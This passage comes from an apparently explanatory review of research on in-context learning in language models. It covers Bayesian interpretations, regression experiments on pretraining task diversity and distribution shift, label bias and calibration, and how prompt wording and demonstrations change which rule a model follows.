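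Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The models continued sequences of simulated coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, and patient records written in words. The researchers checked whether the average prediction drifted and whether the correlations between generated values stayed constant, and compared both with an ideal Bayesian model. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common when the models generated 100 more. On the bell-curve data, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated.

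A third check was whether the models' uncertainty shrank with more data at the rate expected of a Bayesian learner. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral were closer to the Bayesian ideal.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Long sequences give weaker evidence than short ones because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will do so in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. They acknowledge this and mostly use short sequences. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

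The tests rule out the claim that these models are exact Bayesian learners for exchangeable data. They are weaker evidence against the claim that demonstrations select a task roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. Classifying a review does not require the model to generate more reviews, and small errors in the probabilities often do not change the chosen label.

### How much do the violations cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they argue that researchers should measure how much these effects worsen predictions. They use log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happens. If b is the ideal Bayesian prediction, q_g is the model's prediction when the demonstrations are in order g, and q̄ is its average prediction over all orders, then

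average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The left side is the expected extra loss from using a single order, and J is the part that averaging over orders would remove. J is zero if the order has no effect on the predictions. The formula applies only when the order is irrelevant to the task. In a story or a list of instructions, the order may be part of what the user means.

In simulated sequences with two possible symbols, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an extra loss of 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction after 256 observations, compared with 0.039 and 0.022 for four symbols. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies, particularly after few observations, when a symbol that has not yet appeared has an observed frequency of zero. On a regression task, the match to the Bayesian predictions was much worse with little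 data. The 7-billion-parameter model's extra loss was 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 after 100.

The order of the demonstrations can change a model's predictions substantially while adding little to its average loss. Suppose the ideal probability is 60%, and a model gives 70% with one order and 50% with another. The average extra loss is about 0.03 bits, which is within the range that Chlon and colleagues report for simulated symbols. But someone who acts only when the probability exceeds 65% would act with the first order and not with the second. The reply by Chlon and colleagues therefore supports the Bayesian account as an approximation of average predictions, but Falck and colleagues' warning still applies to individual decisions.

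In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of simulated data. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the prompt with five answers the model gave independently removed most of the drift.

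The drift violates the martingale property, but Kim and colleagues regard it as largely temporary. Stable averages are necessary for the property but do not prove that it holds. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's probabilities may also stabilize because it reads and repeats its own earlier answers. This would make the probabilities consistent even if the model had inferred nothing about the question. Their prompts also contained no demonstrations from which it could have inferred a task.

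## Can in-context learning solve tasks unlike those in pretraining?

In-context learning can solve some tasks that never occurred in pretraining, but the clear successes involve new tasks of a familiar kind. An exact Bayesian learner can never select a task that its prior gives zero probability. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained failed on concepts absent from their pretraining documents, though other small networks have done better on unseen tasks. Most of the evidence comes from linear regression, because researchers generate all the pretraining data and so know exactly which tasks are new.

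### Two ways to answer a regression prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on prompts that contain only numbers. Each prompt has its own rule, a list of weights w. An input x_i is a list of random numbers, and its output is

y_i = w·x_i + ε_i

Here w·x_i is the sum of the numbers in x_i, each multiplied by its weight, and ε_i is noise with variance σ², which may be zero. The prompt lists the pairs x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, then ends with a query. Training reduces the squared error of the predicted outputs. The network never receives w, so it must infer the rule from the demonstrations. On new rules, the transformers were about as accurate as least squares, the standard method of finding the weights with the smallest squared error. With similar training, they also learned decision trees and small neural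 networks from demonstrations.

Suppose now that pretraining contained only M different rules, w_1 to w_M. A network could then answer a prompt in two ways.

The *task average* combines the pretraining rules according to how well they fit the demonstrations:

ŵ = Σ_m a_m · w_m, with a_m ∝ exp(−(squared error of w_m) / 2σ²)

The weights a_m add up to 1. This is the Bayesian mixture from the account of task selection above, with equal prior probabilities for the M rules. No other method has a lower expected error on prompts that use those rules.

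*Ridge regression* ignores the list of rules. For a single input number, it estimates the slope as

ŵ = Σ x_i·y_i / (Σ x_i² + σ²)

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz prove in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that ridge regression is the best predictor if every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that any rule is possible. Ridge regression is least squares with an added σ², which pulls the estimate towards zero and so limits the effect of noise.

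For example, suppose the pretraining slopes were −1 and +1, the true slope is 0.3, the demonstrations are (1, 0.3) and (2, 0.6), and σ² is 1.

- Task average: a slope of +1 has a squared error of 0.7² + 1.4² = 2.45, and a slope of −1 has 1.3² + 2.6² = 8.45. The slope of +1 therefore gets e³ ≈ 20 times as much weight, and the estimate is about 0.905.
- Ridge regression: the estimate is (0.3 + 1.2) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.25.

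The table adds two cases. In one, the same two points appear ten times each. In the other, the true slope is one of the pretraining slopes and the demonstrations are (1, 1) and (2, 2).

| True slope | Demonstrations | Task average | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.905 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 1.000 | 0.294 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

If a slope did not appear in pretraining, more demonstrations bring the ridge regression estimate closer to it but move the task average further away, towards the nearest pretraining slope. The task average is the better method for slopes that did appear in pretraining.

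### How many pretraining tasks does a model need?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied M, the number of pretraining rules, to find out which method a trained transformer resembles. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer's error closely followed that of the task average, and it could not solve new tasks. With many more rules, it departed from the task average and solved new tasks too. For small transformers, the change came at about 2^11.5, or roughly 2,900, rules. Above this threshold, their learning curves resembled those of a network trained with an unlimited supply of rules. The total number of pretraining prompts stayed the same, so the improvement came from a greater variety of rules rather than more data.

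"Non-Bayesian" in the title refers to the departure from the task average. Since the task average has the lowest possible error on the pretraining rules, Raventós and colleagues conclude that learning new tasks depends on falling short of this optimum. Training the small transformers for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 gave similar learning curves, so too little training is probably not the cause of the shortfall. Storing and comparing thousands of rules may be hard for a network of limited size, while the ridge regression calculation is the same however many rules there are.

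### Rules from a region missing in pretraining

The new rules in this experiment came from the same distribution as the pretraining rules. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, made the test harder by leaving a region of rules out of pretraining. Each rule is a vector of ten weights with length 1, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The pretraining rules come from a cap, the set of points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The cap covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°. They trained 12 transformers on caps with φ from 15° to 180°, and tested each with 50 demonstrations per prompt on rules at every distance from the pole.

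Without noise, transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did almost equally well everywhere, even on rules nearly opposite the pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. The ideal Bayesian predictor for a cap gives no weight to rules outside it, so it keeps making errors on them no matter how many demonstrations it receives. As in the earlier experiment, the transformers generalised outside the cap because they did not match that predictor.

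Most of a ten-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° contains about 94% of it, and a cap of 135° contains more than 99%. The transformers that generalised therefore had only a small part of the sphere left to generalise to. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the threshold was still near 120° for rules with three weights, where such a cap contains only 75% of the sphere. In both cases, no test rule was more than 60° from the nearest rule in the cap.

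The threshold depended on the type of task but not on the transformer's depth. It was about 135° for sorting inputs into two classes. For a small nonlinear function, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the function's weights.

Generalization to new rules depends on the number of training rules as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 transformers with different caps and between 4 and 2,048 rules. Models trained on too few rules failed on new rules even inside the cap. Models trained on enough rules from a narrow cap succeeded on new rules only inside it.

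Narrow pretraining also helps when there are few demonstrations. Transformers trained on narrow caps were then more accurate than least squares inside those caps, because they needed less evidence to locate a rule within a small region. With many demonstrations, however, the transformer trained on a 15° cap was less accurate than least squares.

### Why other experiments found failure

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Goddard and colleagues, the transformers in that study largely failed on functions outside the pretraining mixture, even when the mixture was diverse.

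The two studies tested different shifts. In the cap experiment, every rule is linear, and without noise, ten demonstrations are enough to determine its ten weights. The correct answer to a prompt therefore does not depend on which part of the sphere the rule came from, and a transformer that has learned least squares can solve the unseen rules the same way. Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the relation between the prompt and its correct answer, which is a concept shift. Suppose a network has learned only to fit straight lines through the origin, and the new rule is y = x². From the demonstrations (1, 1) and (2, 4), least squares gives a slope of 1.8, so the network would answer 5.4 for x = 3 instead of 9. Even with more demonstrations of the curve, this network would still fit a line.

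Transformers can also fail on linear rules that are too unfamiliar. Goddard and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on rules perpendicular to all the pretraining rules. For example, if every pretraining rule used only the first five of ten inputs, a rule that used only the last five would be perpendicular to all of them. Using the last five inputs would never improve the network's predictions in pretraining, so pretraining would not push it to use them. By contrast, even a fairly narrow cap includes rules that give some weight to every input.

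Ahuja and Lopez-Paz kept the distribution of rules fixed and changed the distribution of inputs. In training, each of the ten numbers in an input had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the tests, the mean was 2 for a mild shift and 4 for a severe one, which raised the typical length of an input from about 3.2 to 7.1 and 13, respectively. The formula for ridge regression does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, so these shifts would not affect a network that had learned it. The transformers lost accuracy under the mild shift and no longer learned from the demonstrations under the severe one. They had apparently learned an approximation that works only for inputs similar to those in training.

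The same experiments compared transformers with a simpler network that processes each demonstration separately, averages the results and combines the average with the query. This design suits the task because the order of the demonstrations cannot affect the answer. But the transformers were more accurate without a shift. Under the mild shift, they lost accuracy more gradually, while the simpler network became erratic. Both failed under the severe shift. A network's accuracy without a shift did not predict its performance under one, so researchers have to test robustness separately even in this simple task.

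Goddard and colleagues suspect that these networks failed because their pretraining inputs were not varied enough. When they increased the variety of inputs in their own linear regression experiments, they saw signs of a transition like the one for rules, but the results were noisy.

### Which pretraining tasks prepare a model for a shift?

If the future tasks are unknown, it may help to include some extreme tasks in pretraining. Azizian and Hasan studied this in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* by comparing distributions with light and heavy tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are relatively common. They prove an upper bound on the error in identifying a rule w* from T demonstrations, whose main term is

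c · ln(1 / π(w*)) / T

Here c is a constant and π(w*) is the density of the pretraining distribution at w*. The model may need more demonstrations for rules that were rarer in pretraining.

Suppose w* is a single weight equal to 6. Under a normal distribution with variance 1, ln(1/π) is 18.9. Under a heavy-tailed Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, it is 7.7. A model pretrained on the normal distribution may therefore need about 2.5 times as many demonstrations as one pretrained on the t-distribution. For a weight of 2, the normal distribution has the higher density, so the model pretrained on it has the advantage. In experiments with transformers, light-tailed pretraining distributions also worked better for small shifts and heavy-tailed ones for large shifts.

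Heavy tails have a drawback when pretraining contains few tasks, because a small sample represents such a distribution poorly. In the experiments, their advantage on shifted tasks disappeared when there were few pretraining tasks. Strong dependence between successive data points also made a shortage of tasks more harmful. In one simulated process with strong influence from past values, reducing the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, but the error hardly changed when the influence was weak.

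The bound on identifying a rule assumes that the model makes ideal Bayesian predictions for the whole pretraining distribution. This is compatible with the "non-Bayesian" transformers of Raventós and colleagues. As the list of rules grew, those transformers departed from the ideal predictor for the list and behaved more like the ideal predictor for the distribution the list came from. If the distribution gives a rule no weight, the error need not disappear even with unlimited demonstrations. The result on the number of pretraining tasks has different assumptions, mainly that the model's predictions change smoothly with the data and that dependence within a sequence is limited.

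Even a developer who knows the future tasks may do better by training on a different distribution of tasks, as Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) show in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They calculate the error of a simplified transformer with linear attention, assuming normally distributed inputs and rules. The calculation becomes exact as the numbers of inputs, demonstrations, prompts and rules grow large together.

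In their example, the test rules vary a lot in a few directions and less in the others. When pretraining contains few distinct rules, concentrating them in the main directions even more than the test rules are can lower the test error. The model then learns the most important directions well instead of learning all directions poorly. Too much concentration raises the error again, and the benefit shrinks as the number of distinct pretraining rules grows.

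Letey and colleagues also derived a measure of the mismatch between pretraining and test rules, and checked it on a small transformer with ordinary attention. The measure's rank correlation with the transformer's error was 0.99. A much simpler comparison of the two distributions reached 0.96, so the full theory added little accuracy in this test. The researchers showed the benefit of deliberate mismatch only for the simplified model.

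### Input shifts and attention temperature

When the inputs shift, adjusting only the attention temperature, τ, at test time may help. Attention gives each item in the prompt a weight proportional to exp(score / τ), so a higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) calculate the best temperature for a single attention layer that approximates ordinary attention. They assume normally distributed data and large numbers of inputs and demonstrations. To study the effects of different shifts, they set the layer's parameters using a formula that imitates ridge regression.

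This layer is sensitive to changes in the variances of the inputs and the correlations between them. Changes in the rules or the noise matter mainly when the prompt is short. A shift in the average input has no effect, because the layer effectively subtracts the average. This result does not imply that ordinary transformers can handle large shifts in the average. The transformers in Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, which failed when the average moved far enough, had 12 or 16 layers and learned their own parameters. The theory also assumes that the total size of the shift stays limited as the number of inputs grows, whereas shifting every input by 4 produces a total shift that grows with their number.

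In the simplest case, all test inputs have a variance *a* times as large as in training. With a long prompt, the best temperature is about *a* times the training temperature. Attention scores come from multiplying pairs of inputs, so they grow with the variance, and dividing by a larger temperature offsets that growth. Noisy demonstrations also raise the best temperature, particularly in short prompts. A user would have to know the test distribution to apply the formula. Adjusting a single temperature also probably can't fully correct a shift that increases the variance of some inputs and reduces that of others.

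### A bound based on the distance between tasks

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, prove a more general limit on the damage from a shift. Let P be the distribution of pretraining tasks, Q the distribution of test tasks, and R_P(f) and R_Q(f) the expected loss of a model f on each. Then

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ C · W(P, Q)

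W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the tasks in P would have to move to become those in Q. The constant C depends on how quickly the loss and the model's predictions can change. The proof assumes that both rates are limited and that all inputs and outputs are bounded.

Suppose that inputs are equally often −1 and 1, that pretraining slopes are equally often −1 and 1, and that every test slope is 0.3. Half of the pretraining slopes are 1.3 away from the test slope and the other half are 0.7 away, so W, the average distance, is 1. If the loss is the absolute error and predictions change no faster than the data, C is about 2.4, so the average error can rise by at most about 2.4.

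The error need not rise under this bound, since least squares would solve the new task exactly. The bound is also loose for prompts with k demonstrations, where it gains several terms, one of which shrinks only in proportion to k^(−1/11) for ten inputs and one output. Halving this term takes 2,048 times as many demonstrations, whereas least squares needs only ten in total when there is no noise. The result therefore gives a worst case for many kinds of task but does not predict how well a particular transformer will do.

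### Do these results apply to language models?

The regression experiments show that training a model to predict can produce a general method for solving new tasks, as well as a method for choosing among old ones. Language models may acquire such methods too. But least squares works for every linear rule, and no similarly simple formula covers all of translation, arithmetic and classifying reviews. The experiments also leave out the unusual format of prompts and the meanings of label words.

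The novelty of a language task is also harder to judge. Goddard and colleagues could measure the angle between two rules, but they note that the right measure of similarity is less clear for other kinds of task. Suppose a company uses the code "7" for angry reviews about delivery times. The code may never have occurred in pretraining, but anger and delivery times did, so the task could be called new or a combination of familiar ones. Liu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kwon and colleagues suggesting that apparent success on new tasks may depend on this kind of compatibility with pretraining. Because it is unclear what counts as a separate task, nobody can count the tasks in a web crawl and compare the total with the threshold of 2,900. Azizian and Hasan point out that even in artificial experiments, the number of tasks required varies greatly between settings.

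Azizian and Hasan suggest that text with a long tail of rare tasks and domains could improve in-context learning but somewhat worsen generalisation. They tested only numerical tasks. The earlier experiments they cite in support tested the recognition of written characters, and found that heavier tails helped up to a point.

Demir and Doğan tested a prediction of their theory on Llama 2 7B. They gave the model science questions along with demonstrations, some of which had wrong answers that were related to the question. Adjusting the attention temperature increased the share of exactly correct answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong demonstrations, as the theory predicts. This suggests that noise has the predicted effect in at least one language model. The experiment does not show that the model can learn a new kind of task, since answering science questions was probably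 familiar from pretraining.

The closest practical counterpart to the regression experiments is TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tabular data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) attributes its inductive bias mainly to pretraining on many artificial tasks. TabPFN's developers can choose those tasks, much as researchers choose the rules in a regression experiment, and Azizian and Hasan expect their results to apply directly to such models. The evidence is less clear for language models that work with tables. Rezaee cites Bordt and colleagues, who could not distinguish some apparently strong few-shot results from memorisation of the benchmark.

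## How do wording, labels and examples change the rule a model follows?

A prompt can reverse a model's preference between two rules, but some rules are much harder to impose. In tests of two GPT-3 models in January 2023, suitable label words made both classify by topic instead of sentiment, but almost nothing made them classify reviews by their final punctuation mark. The order and balance of the demonstrations also create preferences. If the demonstrations come from a different source than the query, a model can do worse with them than without them.

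### Which rule does a model use by default?

The film and restaurant reviews are one of many pairs of rules that Si and colleagues tested. They took four tasks with a usual rule, such as sentiment, and paired that rule with alternatives such as the length of the text or the presence of words in capitals. As in the review task, each prompt had sixteen demonstrations that fitted both rules, eight for each label, and the rules disagreed on all 1,200 test items. The share of answers that match a rule h is its h-accuracy:

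h-accuracy = (1/1,200) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer to item x, and 1[…] is 1 if the answer matches the rule and 0 otherwise. With two labels, every answer matches exactly one of the two rules, so their h-accuracies add up to 100%. If 900 answers match sentiment, the h-accuracy is 75% for sentiment and 25% for the alternative.

One model was the original GPT-3, a base model without instruction tuning. The other was text-davinci-002, a later version with instruction tuning and somewhat different pretraining data. The table gives the h-accuracy of the usual rule, averaged over the alternatives:

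| Task | Base model (%) | Instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Is an online comment toxic? | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Is the answer to a question yes or no? | 38.2 | 73.4 |

Both models tended to use sentiment. On the last two tasks, which require comparing two texts, the base model tended to use shallow cues, such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned model tended to use the usual rule. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks.

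Topic was an exception to the average for reviews. When it was the alternative to sentiment, the base model followed sentiment on only 56.1% of the items, compared with 92.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The sixteen reviews were therefore close to ambiguous for the base model, but not for the instruction-tuned one.

A model with an h-accuracy near 50% may use each rule about half the time, or it may use neither. For example, a model that always answers "1" would score 50% on both rules, because the test set is balanced. The results for toxic comments therefore show that the models had no consistent preference, but not that they could apply both rules.

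### Steering a model towards the other rule

Si and colleagues tried four ways of telling the model which rule the user wants. For topic, they were:

- Label words: the prompt asks "Source?" and uses "movie" and "other" in place of 1 and 0.
- Instruction: the prompt begins with a request to predict whether each review is about a film or a restaurant.
- Explanations: each demonstration includes a sentence that states where the review comes from and concludes that the answer is therefore 1 or 0.
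- Disambiguating examples: half of the demonstrations are replaced with reviews on which the two rules disagree, labelled by topic.

The next table shows the intended rule's average h-accuracy without any of these, and how many percentage points each one changed it by. The columns for the usual rule leave out the reviews, where both models already preferred sentiment.

| Change to the prompt | Usual rule, base | Usual rule, tuned | Alternative, base | Alternative, tuned |
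|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting value, %) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had little effect on the base model, which had not been specifically trained to follow them. When the instruction asked it to sort reviews by topic, its h-accuracy for topic fell from 43.9% to 22.4%. The instruction-tuned model responded to all four methods, but even explanations raised its average for the alternative rules to only 64.3%.

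How well a method worked depended heavily on the rule. For the instruction-tuned model and the reviews, the h-accuracy of the alternative rule was:

| Alternative rule | No change (%) | Label words (%) | Instruction (%) | Explanations (%) | Disambiguating examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
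| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

The starting preference against topic was strong, yet three of the four methods reversed it almost completely. The preference against punctuation was only a little stronger, but eight disambiguating reviews barely changed it. In the Bayesian example with 10% label noise, eight such reviews would multiply the odds of the punctuation rule by 9^8, or about 43 million. An ideal learner would need an extreme prior to ignore that much evidence. The model more likely had trouble detecting the feature. Si and colleagues suggest this for surface features such as shared words, which were also hard to impose on the sentence-pair tasks. Explanations raised the punctuation score to 49.5%, but a model that always gives the same answer would get the same score, so the model may not have learned the rule.

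Label words sometimes steered the model toward a feature more effectively than demonstrations did. With "short" and "long" as labels, the model followed length on 72.3% of the reviews, compared with 23.9% when the demonstrations separated length from sentiment. Renaming the labels would have no effect on a supervised classifier.

For CLIP, the class names are the label words. Radford and colleagues gained 5 points of effective robustness by using better class names, largely because these gave CLIP suitable answers to choose from. This does not show that wording can stop CLIP from using a false cue, such as the background, when the class names already fit.

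Nobody appears to have repeated Si and colleagues' test on newer models, but work on related kinds of ambiguity suggests that the problem persists. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested what happens when users leave requirements out of a prompt, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and an automatic check for each. Models often met a requirement that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and a model update was more likely to break the behaviour if the prompt had not asked for it. Putting every requirement in a single prompt also reduced performance, because the models had difficulty following long, complex instructions.

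*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that demonstrations could also change GPT-3's preference for numerical functions that rise steadily.

### Order, recency and the majority label

A model may also prefer one of the labels, whatever the rule. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists three such biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021:

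- Majority-label bias favours the label that occurs most often in the demonstrations.
- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt.
- Common-token bias favours label words that are common in the pretraining text.

If a user lists eight positive reviews and then eight negative ones, recency bias makes "negative" more likely for any new review. Lu and colleagues found that the order of examples has strong effects, and Sclar and colleagues found the same for formatting changes that keep the meaning, such as a different separator between the review and its label. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) notes that such choices can move a model's performance from near chance to the best published level.

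These effects can occur even when the model distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones well. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* gave GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, four labelled sentences from film reviews and varied the mix and order of the labels. The average F1 score, a measure of how accurately the model assigned the two labels, hardly reached 0.8. But when a positive and a negative review were compared at random, the model gave the positive one the higher probability of "positive" more than 95% of the time on average, and this figure changed little with the prompt. The model therefore ranked the reviews well but put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. On average, it also favoured "positive" unless all four examples were negative.

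### How calibration corrects a preference for a label

Calibration moves the boundary without changing the ranking. Let p(y) be the average probability that the model gives to label y over typical inputs, with the prompt held fixed. This is the model's label prior. Let q(y) be the true share of that label. The corrected probability is

corrected p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

Developers seldom know q(y), so most methods assume that all labels are equally common. To estimate p(y), *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* has the model write 100 new reviews in the style of the demonstrations, then averages the model's label probabilities over those reviews. In one example with positive demonstrations, the estimate was 96% for "positive" and 4% for "negative".

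Suppose the model then gives a new review a 90% probability of being positive. Dividing by the label prior gives 0.90/0.96 ≈ 0.94 for "positive" and 0.10/0.04 = 2.5 for "negative". Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 27% and 73%, so the answer becomes "negative". The correction raises the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 96%, so a review that starts at 99% stays positive, with a corrected probability of 80%.

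Assuming equal shares can cause errors. If 90% of the user's reviews are positive, the first review should get 0.9 × 0.94 for "positive" and 0.1 × 2.5 for "negative", so the probability that it is positive is 77%. Calibrating with equal shares would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues' earlier method estimates the label prior with less computation, by giving the model "N/A" in place of a review. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* argues that the model may associate even "N/A" with one of the labels, and that such inputs are rare in pretraining. Across 12 classification tasks and 12 models with up to 33 billion parameters, the paper's method raised average F1 by up to 27 points over uncalibrated prompts and by up to 9 points over earlier calibration methods.

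Correcting the label prior does not change which rule a model prefers. Si and colleagues calibrated the label probabilities in their experiments, and GPT-3 still followed sentiment instead of punctuation. If a model scores a positive restaurant review highly because of its sentiment, moving the decision boundary will not make the score depend on topic.

### When every demonstration has the same label

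Majority-label bias is most severe when one of the labels never appears in the prompt. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) had six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classify short descriptions of animals as "cat" or "dog". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. With balanced labels, they classified 51% to 86% correctly.

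The strongest model, Qwen3-8B, got none of the dog descriptions right with eight "cat" labels, but 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label. A user with a rare class should therefore include at least one example of it. Calibration helped but left a gap of 40 points between uniform and balanced labels.

In Llama 3.2 1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, even with eight "cat" labels, but later layers replaced it. As in GPT-2 XL, the model had the relevant information, but the label bias kept it out of the answer.

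Liu also used five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels in no consistent pattern. The models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this is inconsistent with the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense should give a Bayesian learner no information about the task. But the labels are evidence of which words follow a description in this prompt, and a user who writes eight nonsense labels probably does not expect "dog" as the ninth. The result does show that the labels in the examples define which answers the model treats as likely.

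The experiments are small, with at most 100 test descriptions per model, and the three smallest models were right only 51% to 56% of the time even with balanced labels. Instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when given the same plain text. Putting the prompt in the chat format used in training reduced the gap to 18 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but the benefit varied between model families. The effect did not shrink with model size in Liu's tests, though how far the largest current models share the problem is a separate question.

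### Demonstrations from a different source than the query

Even balanced and correctly labelled demonstrations can mislead a model if they differ from the query. In question-answering experiments by Awadalla and colleagues, in-context models were more robust than fine-tuned ones, although their demonstrations came from another dataset. That comparison does not show whether the demonstrations helped.

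*On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, a 2025 study of six families of open models, tested cases where the demonstrations and test texts differed in domain or dialect, or where the test texts were designed to cause errors. Accuracy was significantly lower than with matching demonstrations, and it fell further as the number of demonstrations grew. Zero-shot prompts that described the target texts closed this gap. A user who wants to classify restaurant reviews but has only labelled film reviews may therefore do better to describe the restaurant reviews than to include the film reviews.

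More demonstrations would be expected to help if they only taught the rule. But they also provide evidence about what kind of text to expect, how it expresses sentiment, and which details matter. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate the correctness of a demonstration from its utility, which they define as

utility = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

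If a demonstration raises the error rate from 10% to 13%, its utility is −3 points, even if its label is right.

Qiu and colleagues produced such cases by changing the inputs of demonstrations. They kept every label correct and left the queries unchanged. For sentiment, they reversed a sentence's meaning and updated its label. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", with the label "negative". For logic puzzles, they added distracting facts and shuffled the statements. For arithmetic problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of marbles in a question about how many there are.

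Qiu and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, including some from 2026. Accuracy dropped most for smaller models, harder tasks and prompts with a larger share of edited demonstrations. On sentiment analysis, some models did worse with 32 demonstrations in the prompt than with none. Every prompt named the task, so the models probably did not mistake it for another. Tests with queries that resembled the edited demonstrations also suggested that the models could interpret the edited sentences. The researchers propose that many examples with "can't" make reversal seem part of the rule, so the model applies it to ordinary reviews with similar wording.

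*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested worked examples that were easier than the question. Models had to find hypotheses that explain a set of observations about categories arranged in a tree. Eight examples with trees as deep as the one in the question helped a little, mainly on the deeper trees. Eight examples with the simplest trees did not significantly improve performance. They were unhelpful rather than harmful, perhaps because they showed a correct but incomplete version of the method.

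### Choosing demonstrations for medical images

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, tested Google's Gemini on four sets of medical images, with demonstrations from different sources than the queries, such as other hospitals. Adding one randomly chosen demonstration lowered accuracy on all four sets, by 0.3 points for tissue that may contain a tumour, 3.7 for chest X-rays, 4.2 for skin diseases and 8.2 for types of pneumonia. The change of source may not be the only reason, because a prompt with one demonstration also contains only one label, the situation where Liu found the strongest label bias.

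The researchers then tried 50 different demonstrations for each of 77 tissue images. Zero-shot accuracy was about 55%, but for 73 of the images at least one demonstration led to the right answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better selection could raise accuracy by 40 points. This estimate is too optimistic because it depends on choosing the demonstration after seeing the answer. With two classes and 50 attempts, a model that guessed at random would also be right at least once on practically every image.

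Choosing demonstrations that looked similar to the query was of limited help because the CLIP encoder used to compare the images performed close to chance on them. Zhou and colleagues trained the encoder on labelled images from the source hospitals so that images of the same class had similar vectors, whichever hospital they came from. With seven demonstrations selected by this encoder, Gemini's accuracy exceeded its zero-shot accuracy by 34.2 points on the tissue images and 16.9 points on skin diseases.

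The gains are large, but the method is no longer purely in-context learning. If the trained encoder works well, most of the selected demonstrations have the query's correct label, and Gemini could answer correctly by copying the majority label. The encoder may then be doing much of the classification.

### Explanations as a remedy

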